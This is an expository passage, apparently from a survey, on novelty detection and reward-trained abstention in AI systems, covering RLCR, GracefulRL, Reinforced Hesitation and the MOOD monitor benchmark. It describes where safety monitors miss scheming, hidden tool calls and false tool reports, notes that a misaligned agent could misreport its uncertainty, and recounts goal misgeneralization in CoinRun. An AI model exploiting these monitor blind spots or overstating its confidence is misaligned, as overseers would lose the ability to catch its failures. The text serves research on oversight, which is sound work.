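Suppose the coffee robot predicts how many millilitres a machine will pour. It has plenty of data on one worn-out machine, so its predictions are right on average, but the pours vary a lot. It has no data on a second machine, which is more consistent but pours on average 4 ml more than the robot predicts. The expected squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the noise.

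| Machine | Average miss | Standard deviation of the noise | Expected squared error | Noise variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worn-out, familiar | 0 ml | 5 ml | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Regular, novel | 4 ml | 3 ml | 25 | 9 | 16 |

Even a perfect loss predictor would give the machines the same score. The excess error is above zero only for the novel machine, the only one the robot can still learn about. It would also stay at zero for the worn-out machine if somebody painted it red and the robot's predictions remained correct. There is no comparable reason to expect the other signals in this section to be unaffected by such nuisance novelty.

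But the robot has to estimate 25 and 9 for a machine it has never seen. If it estimates noise by assuming that all machines are as erratic as the worn-out one, it will subtract 25 and report an excess error of zero. Like a classifier trained on labelled outliers, the error predictor has to extrapolate.

Leaving out data at random would hardly prepare the second model for new situations, because the examples left out would come from machines that also appear in the rest of the data. Leaving out every example from one machine at a time would be better, because it would show how the robot's predictions fail on a new machine, though not how they fail when a vase is in the way.

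Lahlou and colleagues also give the error predictor the estimated density of the training data at x as an input. The predictor can then learn from the errors how much low density matters, instead of flagging every rare input.

### What happens as familiar data accumulates

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* objects more generally to treating epistemic uncertainty as a sign of novelty, because a classifier's uncertainty about labels is not the same thing as novelty. A classifier is uncertain in this way because limited data leaves several settings of its parameters plausible. With unlimited familiar data, only one setting would remain plausible, and the classifier would have no epistemic uncertainty about any input, even a vase that was as novel as before.

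The paper illustrates this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. The researchers took features from a pretrained network and estimated the uncertainty in the final layer's parameters. As they added training data, that uncertainty shrank and detection got worse, falling towards the level of a classifier with a single fixed set of parameters.

This seems right as a point about definitions. Whether a signal disappears depends on whether familiar data determines every parameter, and it may not. In the two-feature example, the second feature was always zero, so no amount of familiar data would determine its weight, and the RND score for (3, 1) would stay at 1.21.

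The situation changes if the second feature varies even slightly. Suppose its standard deviation is 0.01, and a Bayesian model estimates the weight from noisy outcomes, with a variance of 1 for both the noise and its initial uncertainty. The remaining variance after n examples is

1 / (1 + 0.0001n)

This is 0.5 after 10,000 examples and about 0.01 after a million. By then the model's prediction for (3, 1) has almost no uncertainty, even though the input is still 100 standard deviations from anything familiar.

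RND has the same weakness, although its target contains no noise. Gradient descent corrects the second weight about 10,000 times more slowly than it would if the feature had a standard deviation of 1, but with enough training the weight is corrected and the score fades. Either more data or longer training can therefore erase the signal wherever familiar inputs vary a little in the direction of the novelty. The scores of Yu and colleagues and of Mouchon could also fade, because they too depend on a predictor failing to generalise.

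The argument applies differently to excess error, because a robot with unlimited experience of the worn-out machine would still be wrong by 4 ml about the new one. The true excess error doesn't shrink, but the estimate might. Errors on left-out familiar data would approach pure noise, and the error predictor would learn to always predict zero excess error. Leaving out all the data from some machines would prevent this for new machines.

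Measuring excess error also requires a correct answer to compare the prediction with. There is one for a cup of coffee, but a classifier whose only labels are "mug" and "spoon" has no correct label for a vase, so someone has to decide how much loss to assign to the mistake.

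## Can a system be rewarded for recognising that it should not proceed?

In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. If the reward penalises mistakes and also gives some credit for a safe fallback, the system can learn when to stop from the results of its own attempts, without labels for unfamiliar inputs or a separate error predictor. But it makes those attempts only in the situations that training includes.

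### When proceeding pays

Suppose the coffee robot receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for falling back, where c is between 0 and 1. If its chance of success is p, its average reward for proceeding is p, so proceeding is better than falling back only if p is greater than c.

Another common scheme gives +1 for success, 0 for falling back and −λ for an error. Proceeding then earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if

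p > λ / (1 + λ)

The threshold is 0.5 for λ = 1, 0.91 for λ = 10 and 0.99 for λ = 100. The two schemes are equivalent, because adding λ to every reward in the second and dividing by 1 + λ gives the first, with c = λ/(1 + λ).

Standard reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers has c = 0. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right is still worth making.

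### Rewarding an honest probability

Instead of fixing the threshold before training, a developer can reward the system for stating its chance of success and choose the threshold afterwards. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did this for language models with a method called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

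y − (q − y)²

The squared term is the *Brier score*. If the answer has a chance p of being correct, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. When p = 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for a report of 0.7, 0.45 for 0.5 and 0.40 for 1. An honest report earns p² on average, which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

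Without the first y in the reward, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence. Damani and colleagues see this risk in earlier methods that rewarded calibration alone. A logarithmic penalty brings the problem back even with that y. The expected reward for an honest report is then p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which at p = 0.5 is −0.19, lower than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence.

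They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They also trained a version on mathematics. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training and with a separate classifier trained to predict whether the ordinary model's answers were correct. *Calibration error* is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. AUROC here is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

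| Trained on | Source of confidence | Calibration error, same kind of task | Calibration error, other tasks | AUROC, same kind of task | AUROC, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Ordinary training | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | Separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics | Ordinary training | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
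| Mathematics | Separate classifier | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

RLCR was almost as accurate as ordinary training on HotpotQA (62.1% against 63.0%), and it made the model's stated confidence far more informative. After training on HotpotQA, its calibration error was seven times higher on other tasks than on HotpotQA, though still less than half that of ordinary training. The classifier trained on mathematics separated right from wrong answers fairly well on mathematics, but barely better than guessing on other tasks. RLCR's ability to rank answers by confidence transferred to other tasks almost perfectly from HotpotQA and less well from mathematics. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error on unfamiliar tasks often remains high in absolute terms.

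### How training can collapse into always falling back

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, reward the decision to stop instead of a stated confidence. They use the first scheme, which gives 1 for success, c for fallback and 0 for error. Depending on the task, the fallback might be saying "I don't know", restoring a database, or handing the work to another model. In their experiments, standard training often failed to produce the behaviour this reward calls for.

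The standard methods are *policy gradients*, which sample several attempts at a task and make the ones with above-average rewards more likely. Early in training, a model might succeed on 20% of its attempts. If c is 0.4, falling back earns more reward on average than trying, so training makes fallback more likely. Falling back is the right choice given the model's current ability, but the model then makes fewer attempts and has less chance to improve.

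The model can also get stuck falling back on almost every task. Let p_S, p_F and p_E be the probabilities of success, fallback and error on a task, so that the average reward is p_S + c p_F. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient of the average reward shrinks towards zero as the probability of any one outcome approaches 1. In the simplest possible model, with one logit per outcome, the gradient for the success logit is p_S × (1 − average reward). If the model falls back 98% of the time, succeeds 1% of the time and errs 1% of the time, with c = 0.4, this gradient is only 0.006, because successes are too rare to have much effect on training.

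The proposed remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each task:

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

The first logarithm falls without limit as successes disappear, and both fall without limit as errors take over, so they act as barriers that keep training away from those extremes. In the example, the gradient for the success logit rises from 0.006 to 0.594. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient does not vanish near either extreme, but their proof covers exact gradients rather than the noisy estimates used in practice. It also assumes that some change to the model's parameters would still make a better outcome more likely.

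In practice, GracefulRL samples N attempts at a task and counts the successes, N_S, and the fallbacks, N_F. Each success gets the weight

(1 − c)/(N_S + ε) + c/(N_S + N_F + ε)

A fallback gets only the second term, and an error gets nothing. The constant ε keeps the weights from becoming too large when successes are rare. If 32 attempts include one success, 30 fallbacks and one error, with c = 0.4 and ε = 1, the success gets a weight of 0.3125 and each fallback gets 0.0125. The success therefore counts 25 times as much as a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the plain reward.

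The new objective also softens the threshold. Suppose the model either falls back or attempts the task, and each attempt has a fixed chance p of success. The objective is highest if the model attempts the task with probability (1 − c)/(1 − p), or always if that number exceeds 1. As before, the model should always attempt the task when p is at least c. But with c = 0.8 and p = 0.5, it should attempt the task 40% of the time, whereas under the plain reward it should always fall back.

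### Mazes, mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues first tested a small network in a maze. The network earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal within 50 steps and c for going to a safe square, which it could reach from the start through a clear passage. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With c = 0.4, networks trained with two common policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, learned within a few updates to go to the safe square every time. With c = 0.1, the network trained with RLOO stopped using the safe square entirely. With c = 0.2, it still went sometimes for the goal and sometimes for the safe square, but improvement soon stalled. Rewarding random behaviour did not help.

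GracefulRL reached the goal more often and made fewer errors than two stronger alternatives. But at c = 0.8 it still collapsed when training used 16 or 32 attempts per update, retreating to the safe square every time. It kept reaching the goal only in the run with 64 attempts per update.

For mathematics, they trained two small Qwen3 models with five values of c at once. Each problem came with a sentence indicating the value, from "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure" for c = 0 to "Be quite careful and avoid guessing" for c = 0.8. On the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at c = 0 to 8.9% at c = 0.8, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

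These figures imply that the cautious setting abstained on about 73% of the problems. If the optimistic setting never abstained, it solved 20.9% of the problems and the cautious one solved 17.8%, so two-thirds of the cautious setting's answers were right, compared with about one-fifth of the optimistic setting's. This is a large improvement, but it falls short of the 80% accuracy that a threshold of 0.8 requires. Under its own reward, the cautious setting would have scored slightly more by always abstaining (0.80 against 0.76). The softened threshold may explain part of this gap, and overconfidence the rest.

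Across the mathematics tests, GracefulRL solved more problems at a given error rate than RLCR with a confidence threshold. However, RLCR did not work well in this setup. The smaller model used only three confidence values (0, 0.1 and 0.2), and the larger model's accuracy on AIME peaked early and then declined while its calibration kept improving.

The third test was Minesweeper, in which a player uncovers safe squares on a grid and loses by uncovering a mine. A language model played on a 6 by 6 board with six mines and a limited number of turns. Running out of turns without hitting a mine counted as a fallback. The model could always avoid risk by using its turns on squares that were already visible. Arora and colleagues trained it on puzzles with 8 turns and tested it on 500 new puzzles with 12.

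| Training | c | Solved | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward for fallback | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

Without a reward for fallback, errors became more common late in the game, when a risky move was the only way left to earn anything. At c = 0.5, the model made fewer errors and solved more puzzles. Arora and colleagues suggest that it learned to stay in safer positions from which it could still win. The gain in solved puzzles seems to rest on one training run per setting, so it may not be reliable.

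### Reinforced Hesitation and other abstention rewards

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, use the second scheme and call it *Reinforced Hesitation*. They first checked whether training was necessary by telling 11 leading models, all since replaced by newer ones, that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer, earn 1 for a correct one and earn 0 for "I don't know". The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 1,273 medical questions, none of the models abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o's abstention rate did rise in response to the penalty, from 4.9% to 20.8%.

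Mohamadi and colleagues then trained a separate copy of a small Qwen model for each value of λ. The table gives the results on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems:

| λ | Threshold | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% |
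| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% |

These figures fit the threshold rule quite well. Raising λ from 5 to 10 removed about 19 percentage points of correct answers and 2.5 points of wrong ones, so about 88% of the answers lost were correct. This lies between the two thresholds of 0.83 and 0.91. The steps from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 5 also fit, but the step from 1 to 2 does not. This is only a rough check, because each row comes from a separately trained model.

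Ordinary policy gradients worked here even at λ = 10, equivalent to c = 0.91, whereas in the maze they collapsed at c = 0.3. The models' ability may explain the difference. A model that can solve most problems gets more reward by trying than by abstaining, so training doesn't push it to abstain on everything. On a set of logic puzzles, however, Mohamadi and colleagues saw collapse at λ = 20. At λ = 10, abstention on easy puzzles rose to 97% early in training before falling back to 10%.

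They had less success with a single model given the penalty in its prompt. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points for the separate models. Arora and colleagues' single model responded much more strongly to its five sentences, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show why.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) varies the abstention reward and also finds that its size controls the trade-off between accuracy and false answers. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), the model can abstain at any point in its reasoning, which immediately stops the answer and triggers the fallback.

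### Learning from failure in training

All of these rewards depend on the chance of success in training tasks, not directly on whether a situation is new. This is explicit in *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains agents that search for information. It first measures how often a model without the option to abstain answers each training question correctly. The base reward for refusing is one minus a scaled version of that rate, and training adjusts this reward if the model refuses too often or too rarely. The model therefore learns to refuse questions like the ones it used to get wrong.

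With this kind of reward, the coffee robot learns to tell easy scenes from hard ones, whether or not they are familiar. If training includes identical mugs, the robot can learn to stop in front of them. It can also learn to continue on a repainted worktop, so rewards handle nuisance novelty better than density models do.

But if training never includes a vase, the reward provides no evidence about what to do with one. Suppose one version of the robot stops only when it can't tell two mugs apart, while another also stops for any unfamiliar object. If every object in training is familiar, both versions earn the same reward. The version that training produces depends on how the network generalises.

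Success in training can even remove the fallback. If the robot succeeds 99% of the time in every training scene and c is 0.8, falling back never increases its expected reward, so training does nothing to preserve the behaviour for later. The robot may also be correct to predict success when it sees the vase, because it can probably still make the coffee. If the reward measures only the coffee, breaking the vase does not reduce it.

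The written reasoning of Arora and colleagues' models gives some idea of what they learned. One abstained after its algebra led to a contradiction. Another couldn't find a suitable method, and a third mentioned how long the problem was taking. These signs that an attempt is going badly could well carry over to new kinds of hard problem. They are less useful for a robot that could break something on its first attempt, and it may encounter a vase without any of these signs appearing.

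Mohamadi and colleagues' experiments also suggest that abstention depends partly on how a particular attempt goes, and not only on the problem. When their λ = 1 model abstained on a logic puzzle, they asked it again, up to 64 times. Its abstention rate fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and its success rate rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so its error rate rose from about 3% to 7%.

### Transfer to unanswerable questions

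Arora and colleagues tested their larger mathematics model on AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets in which some questions have no proper answer. Such a question might lack necessary information, rest on a false premise or concern something nobody knows. The subjects include medicine, history and moral dilemmas, so the test is quite different from the competition problems used in training.

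The measure was the *F1 score* for abstention, which combines recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained) with precision (the share of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions). The average F1 rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a general assistant of the same size, scored 0.590.

This is evidence that caution learned in mathematics affects behaviour elsewhere, but it is weaker than it looks. About 44.7% of the test questions were unanswerable, so a system that abstained on every question would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.447 and an F1 of about 0.62. The cautious setting scored only slightly higher than that, and the general assistant scored slightly lower. The comparison is approximate because the 0.62 is calculated over all questions together, while the published scores are averages over datasets.

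In the model's favour, AbstentionBench counts it as a mistake when the model abstains on an answerable question that is too hard for it, although GracefulRL trains it to do this. On the other hand, the sentence for c = 0.8 contains an explicit instruction to be careful, which the model might have followed even before this training. Giving the model the same sentences before training would have shown how much the reward added.

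A question can be familiar and still be unanswerable. "What will the weather be in Paris a year from today?" is an ordinary question without a known answer. AbstentionBench compares answerable questions with unanswerable ones, so it can't show whether a model recognises a new kind of situation in which an answer exists but the model's answer would be wrong.

How often a model abstains also varies greatly with the kind of unanswerable question. *TIAR* (2026) reports several configurations for another abstention reward in which recall was 95.7% to 100% on questions with unknown answers, but 45.6% to 47.0% on questions with a false premise. A good average can therefore hide a category of question on which the model usually fails to abstain.

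Mohamadi and colleagues trained models on one set of medical questions, MedMCQA, and found the same trade-off between errors and abstentions on another, MedQA. This supports using such a model on new questions within a field, but because both sets cover medicine, it provides little evidence about new kinds of situation.

### Hiding whole families of situations

A more direct design would reward a system for flagging kinds of situation that it has never practised. For the coffee robot, it could work as follows:

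1. Sort the training situations into families, such as vases, spills, pets and phones.
2. Train several copies of the robot's task network, each with different families hidden from it.
3. Train one shared flagging component that reads a copy's internal features. Reward it for flagging the families hidden from that copy and for not flagging the ones that copy practised.
4. Test the component on families that played no part in step 3.

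With only one copy, the component could learn that vases and pets are things to flag, which would be outlier exposure again. With several copies, it should flag a picture of a vase for one copy but not for another. It therefore has to find signs in a copy's features that show whether that copy was trained on vases, because recognising vases isn't enough to get both cases right.

Even then, twenty families give the component only twenty examples of an unfamiliar kind of thing, however many pictures each family contains. The component must also generalise from these examples, so a new object whose features look like those of a practised family would still go undetected.

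It might also raise needless flags. If paint colours were one of the families, it would learn to flag new paint even when the robot could continue safely. The developer could instead reward a flag only when the copy would have failed. The system would again learn to flag expected failure, but failure would be measured on situations that the copy had not practised. This resembles training an error predictor by leaving out all the data from one coffee machine at a time.

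Training several copies is expensive, and hiding a family from a language model is particularly hard. Plaut notes that a situation can be unfamiliar compared with the later stages of a model's training but familiar from its enormous initial training data, which developers often don't publish. Even if developers removed pets from the reward-based stage, the initial data would still have included a great deal of text about them.

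Neither Arora and colleagues nor Mohamadi and colleagues trained their models this way. Damani and colleagues came somewhat closer by removing paragraphs from HotpotQA, but this withheld the facts needed for particular questions rather than a whole kind of question. Arora and colleagues leave generalisation to unseen tasks for future research.

### Learning how much novelty to tolerate

A reward can also be used to train an agent how to respond to a novelty score from another source. The agent then doesn't have to learn to recognise novelty from the reward, but it still has to learn without making irreparable mistakes. Plaut illustrates the difficulty with an agent that must choose between two actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without further information, the agent can find out which is which only by taking one, and it can't reverse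 that choice.

In a theorem that he proved with Sarah Liaw in 2026, the agent can measure how far each situation is from familiar ones. At every step it either proceeds or takes a fallback worth 0. If it takes the fallback, it doesn't find out what proceeding would have earned. The reward for proceeding is positive in a fully familiar situation and can't drop suddenly as distance increases. For example, if the reward starts at 1 and falls by at most 2 per unit of distance, it is at least 0.2 at a distance of 0.4 but could be as low as −0.2 at 0.6.

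The agent can therefore explore slightly unfamiliar situations at little risk. It proceeds in situations near those it knows unless it has enough evidence that the reward there is negative, and it always falls back in distant ones. How far it explores depends on how long it will operate. Liaw and Plaut prove that if situations are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the agent's average loss compared with the best possible policy approaches zero over time.

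The theorem assumes a perfect novelty score, which no method can yet provide. The assumption about gradual change may also fail. A vase at the edge of the worktop may look almost identical to one a centimetre further out, although only the second falls.

### Agents that misreport their uncertainty

A reward-trained flag is part of the agent's own behaviour, so an agent with aims of its own might not raise it. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. But he intends the method for the training that is meant to produce an aligned agent, not as a monitor for catching misaligned agents after deployment. That training may continue during deployment. An agent that is uncertain about its true objective has a reason to ask for help, because the answer tells it more about that objective.

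This reply is reasonable, but it limits what the method can guarantee. The reward for honest reporting works only while someone checks the results. Under RLCR, a model that reports 0.9 when its true chance is 0.3 loses an average of (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.36 more in training than if it had reported 0.3. If nobody marks its answers after deployment, it loses nothing by overstating its confidence. Plaut himself describes the change from supervised to unsupervised operation as an important kind of distribution shift, so honest reporting also has to generalise to a situation that training can't fully reproduce.

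A separate density model that scores the robot's camera images would not depend on the robot's honesty. It could still miss the vase for any of the reasons that make density misleading, and a robot that controls its own camera could point it away from the vase.

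## How do these signals perform in language models and agents?

Language-model developers often run a separate monitor, usually a *guard model*, which is a second network trained on labelled conversations to estimate how likely a conversation is to be unsafe. Developers can label only the kinds of failure they have thought of, so the guard model may miss others. A novelty score could help catch these. Until recently, researchers had tested this idea mainly on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.

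### A benchmark of unfamiliar failures

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, introduced a broader test called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). Existing guard models have trained on so much safety data that it is hard to find a failure they haven't seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations and kept seven kinds of failure out of it:

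- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant complies with a harmful request in disguise.
- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends to have a tool it lacks, or reports success after a tool returned an error.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant uses a tool for something the user didn't ask for and doesn't mention it.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and an intention to avoid detection.
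- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully.
- **Controlling:** the assistant steers the user towards actions that harm the user.

In the last three sets, the users' prompts come from the same source as the training prompts, so only the assistant's response is unusual.

Feng and colleagues set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, so each raised about 22 false alarms on them.

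They combined the guard model with three other scores. *Perplexity* measures how surprising the tokens (words or parts of words) are on average under a language model fine-tuned to predict safe conversations one token at a time. This language model is a density model of text. The Mahalanobis distance compares the guard model's internal features with those of safe training conversations. For *stated uncertainty*, a model fine-tuned to follow general instructions processes the conversation and estimates how certain it is that the assistant behaved properly.

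The combined score is

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_novelty(x)

with λ as large as possible without reducing recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The unfamiliar failures played no part in choosing λ.

The table shows recall with monitors built from Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model that Google released in 2024.

| Type of failure | Guard model alone | + perplexity | + Mahalanobis | + both | + stated uncertainty |
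|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 52.5% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 48.1% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 77.9% |
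| Familiar failures | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% | 91.2% |
| Published average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% | 41.2% |
| Average without familiar failures | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 34.0% |

The published average covers all eight rows, including the failures that the guard model was trained on. The last row leaves these out, so it better measures how well each monitor handles new kinds of failure. By that measure, the two density-based scores together raised recall from 31.3% to 39.2%. The gain is concentrated in failures that the guard model already caught fairly often. Every combination caught less than a tenth of the tool deceptions and less than a tenth of the insecure code.

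An ensemble of five guard models, which used the highest alarm score among its members, did slightly worse than a single one (a published average of 37.1%). The five models' outputs were highly correlated, so there was little disagreement for the ensemble to use.

Feng and colleagues argue that adding novelty detection can help more than using a much larger guard model. In the Qwen2.5 family, a 1.5-billion-parameter monitor with both density-based scores had a published average of 36.7%, against 36.0% for a 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. The pattern did not hold for Gemma, where the smallest monitor reached 34.8% with both scores and the largest guard model reached 40.4% alone. Adding both scores to the largest Gemma model raised its average by only 0.4 percentage points. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

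### Why averaging hides a short anomaly

Perplexity helped detect sycophancy but not tool deception, and Feng and colleagues found the reason by looking at individual tokens. Flattery makes many tokens in a response surprising, but a false claim about a tool may involve only a few surprising tokens, which barely change the average over the whole conversation.

Suppose that ordinary conversations have an average surprise of 2 nats per token, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between conversations. A threshold that flags the top 1% of conversations would be about 2.47 nats. In a conversation of 400 tokens, a flattering answer might contain 120 tokens with a surprise of 4 nats each. This raises the average to 2.6, so the monitor flags the conversation. A false report of success might contain only 8 tokens with a surprise of 7 nats each. Each of these tokens is far more surprising, but the average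 rises only to 2.1, well below the threshold.

Adding perplexity to the guard model's score lowered recall on hidden tool calls from 2.8% to 0.1%. The combined score is held to the same 1% false alarm rate as the guard model alone. If safe conversations with unusual wording account for some of those false alarms, the threshold has to rise, and failures in ordinary wording then score below it and are missed.

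The features again mattered at least as much as the detector. The Mahalanobis distance worked best with the last token's features, with a published average of 44.8%, compared with 39.3% when the features were averaged over all tokens. Dilution from averaging doesn't explain the whole difference, because the last token's features from the Gemma model before guard training gave only 39.4%. Feng and colleagues point out that a guard model makes its safe-or-unsafe decision from the last token, so training concentrates relevant information there.

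A plot of the largest Qwen guard model's features showed which failures looked unfamiliar. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling responses also lay near this line, so using the distance improved recall on them relatively little. Tool deceptions and insecure code lay further away, and recall on them rose by a larger proportion, but it started near zero. For insecure code, it rose from 0% to 3.2%.

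### The cost of flagging harmless conversations

To measure false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar input, Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard model alone flagged none of them. Adding stated uncertainty raised the share to 1.1%, and adding perplexity raised it to 10.9%. With the Mahalanobis distance, the monitor flagged 98.4%.

At the same threshold, this monitor flagged only 1.8% of the conversations with insecure code. Its features responded far more strongly to a harmless change of language than to a dangerous flaw in a program. This is nuisance novelty on a large scale, and it shows that a false positive rate measured on familiar data can be a poor predictor of the rate in a new population of users.

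When Feng and colleagues added just 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, the share of flagged Swahili conversations fell to 7.6%, while the published average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The formula for the distance offers a likely explanation of how 20 examples among tens of thousands could have such an effect. Suppose the detector uses 50,000 familiar conversations, which have a variance of 0.01 in one direction of feature space. A Swahili conversation 10 units away in that direction contributes 10²/0.01 = 10,000 to the squared distance. Adding twenty such conversations raises the variance by about 10² × 20/50,000 = 0.04, to 0.05, which reduces the contribution to 2,000.

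The same change would make a harmful Swahili conversation look less unusual, so detecting it would depend more on the guard model. MOOD contains no harmful conversations in Swahili, so it can't show whether the guard model would catch them. Flagging none of the safe ones is a good result only if the guard model can still recognize harmful content in Swahili.

### What more training examples add

Developers could instead train the guard model on more kinds of failure. Feng and colleagues tested this by training guard models on six of the seven unfamiliar types and measuring recall on the seventh. The Gemma 2 9B results show where this helped more than novelty detection.

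| Type of failure | Original guard model | Original + both density-based scores | Guard model trained on the other six types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 70.0% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.7% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 2.2% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% | 81.6% |
| Sycophancy | 49.9% | 59.9% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
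| Average | 31.3% | 39.2% | 51.8% |

On average, the additional training helped more than the density-based scores, both for this model and for the other five base models in the study. But the advantage came almost entirely from scheming and the two kinds of tool deception. The two tool-deception sets resemble each other, so training on one partly prepares a model for the other. Novelty detection did slightly better on sycophancy and controlling responses, and clearly better on jailbreaks. The paper doesn't report results for adding density-based scores to the more broadly trained guard models, which might have combined these strengths.

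Feng and colleagues tested whether training on diverse failure types helps beyond the chance that one of the six types resembles the seventh. They trained six separate guard models, each with one additional type, and counted a failure as caught if any of them flagged it. The single model trained with all six types did much better than this group on scheming (81.6% against 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7% against 23.5%). It did worse on jailbreaks, and the results were close on the other types. They concluded that diverse training helps with some new failures but isn't reliable.

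The comparison probably understates how well diverse training works. Each of the six models could flag 1% of familiar safe conversations, so the group could flag up to 6%, while the single model could flag at most 1%.

None of these experiments fully tests a learned surprise signal. The guard models were trained to recognise harm, not novelty. The model that stated its uncertainty was trained only to follow instructions. Used alone, it performed erratically, catching 10.3% of failures with Gemma 2 9B and 25.0% with the largest Qwen model, but 0% with three of the other four. Feng and colleagues also excluded detectors that train on examples of unfamiliar inputs. Nobody in this study trained a component to predict a monitor's errors on unfamiliar conversations, or rewarded one for flagging them.

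### The agent that ignored the coin

Agents raise a further difficulty because an unfamiliar situation may look almost the same as a familiar one. Plaut describes an example from his 2026 study with Pavel Czempin and others. The example uses CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must jump over obstacles and avoid enemies to reach a coin.

During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. The researchers then placed the coin at random. The agent often jumped over it and continued to the right-hand wall, still avoiding enemies skilfully. It had learned to reach the wall, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. This is called *goal misgeneralization*. As with the tanks and the weather, the training data did not determine which of the two goals was correct.

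The researchers let the agent ask for help from a mentor, a second agent that could play the new levels well. Once asked, the mentor played the rest of the level. The researchers compared methods by their average score at each *ask-for-help percentage*, a measure of how often the agent asks. Varying a method's threshold changes this percentage, which gives a curve of scores for each method.

The baseline handed control to the mentor at the start of each level with a fixed probability p. Its average score is p times the mentor's average plus (1 − p) times the agent's, so it moves along a straight line between the two as p changes. A detector beats this line only if it picks out levels or moments where the mentor is especially useful.

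Two established kinds of detector, an ensemble and Deep SVDD, did not outperform it. Deep SVDD is a *one-class detector*, which learns to map familiar observations close to a single point and scores new ones by their distance from that point. The researchers tested Deep SVDD on both the game images and the agent's internal features. They hypothesize that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than such detectors were developed to find.

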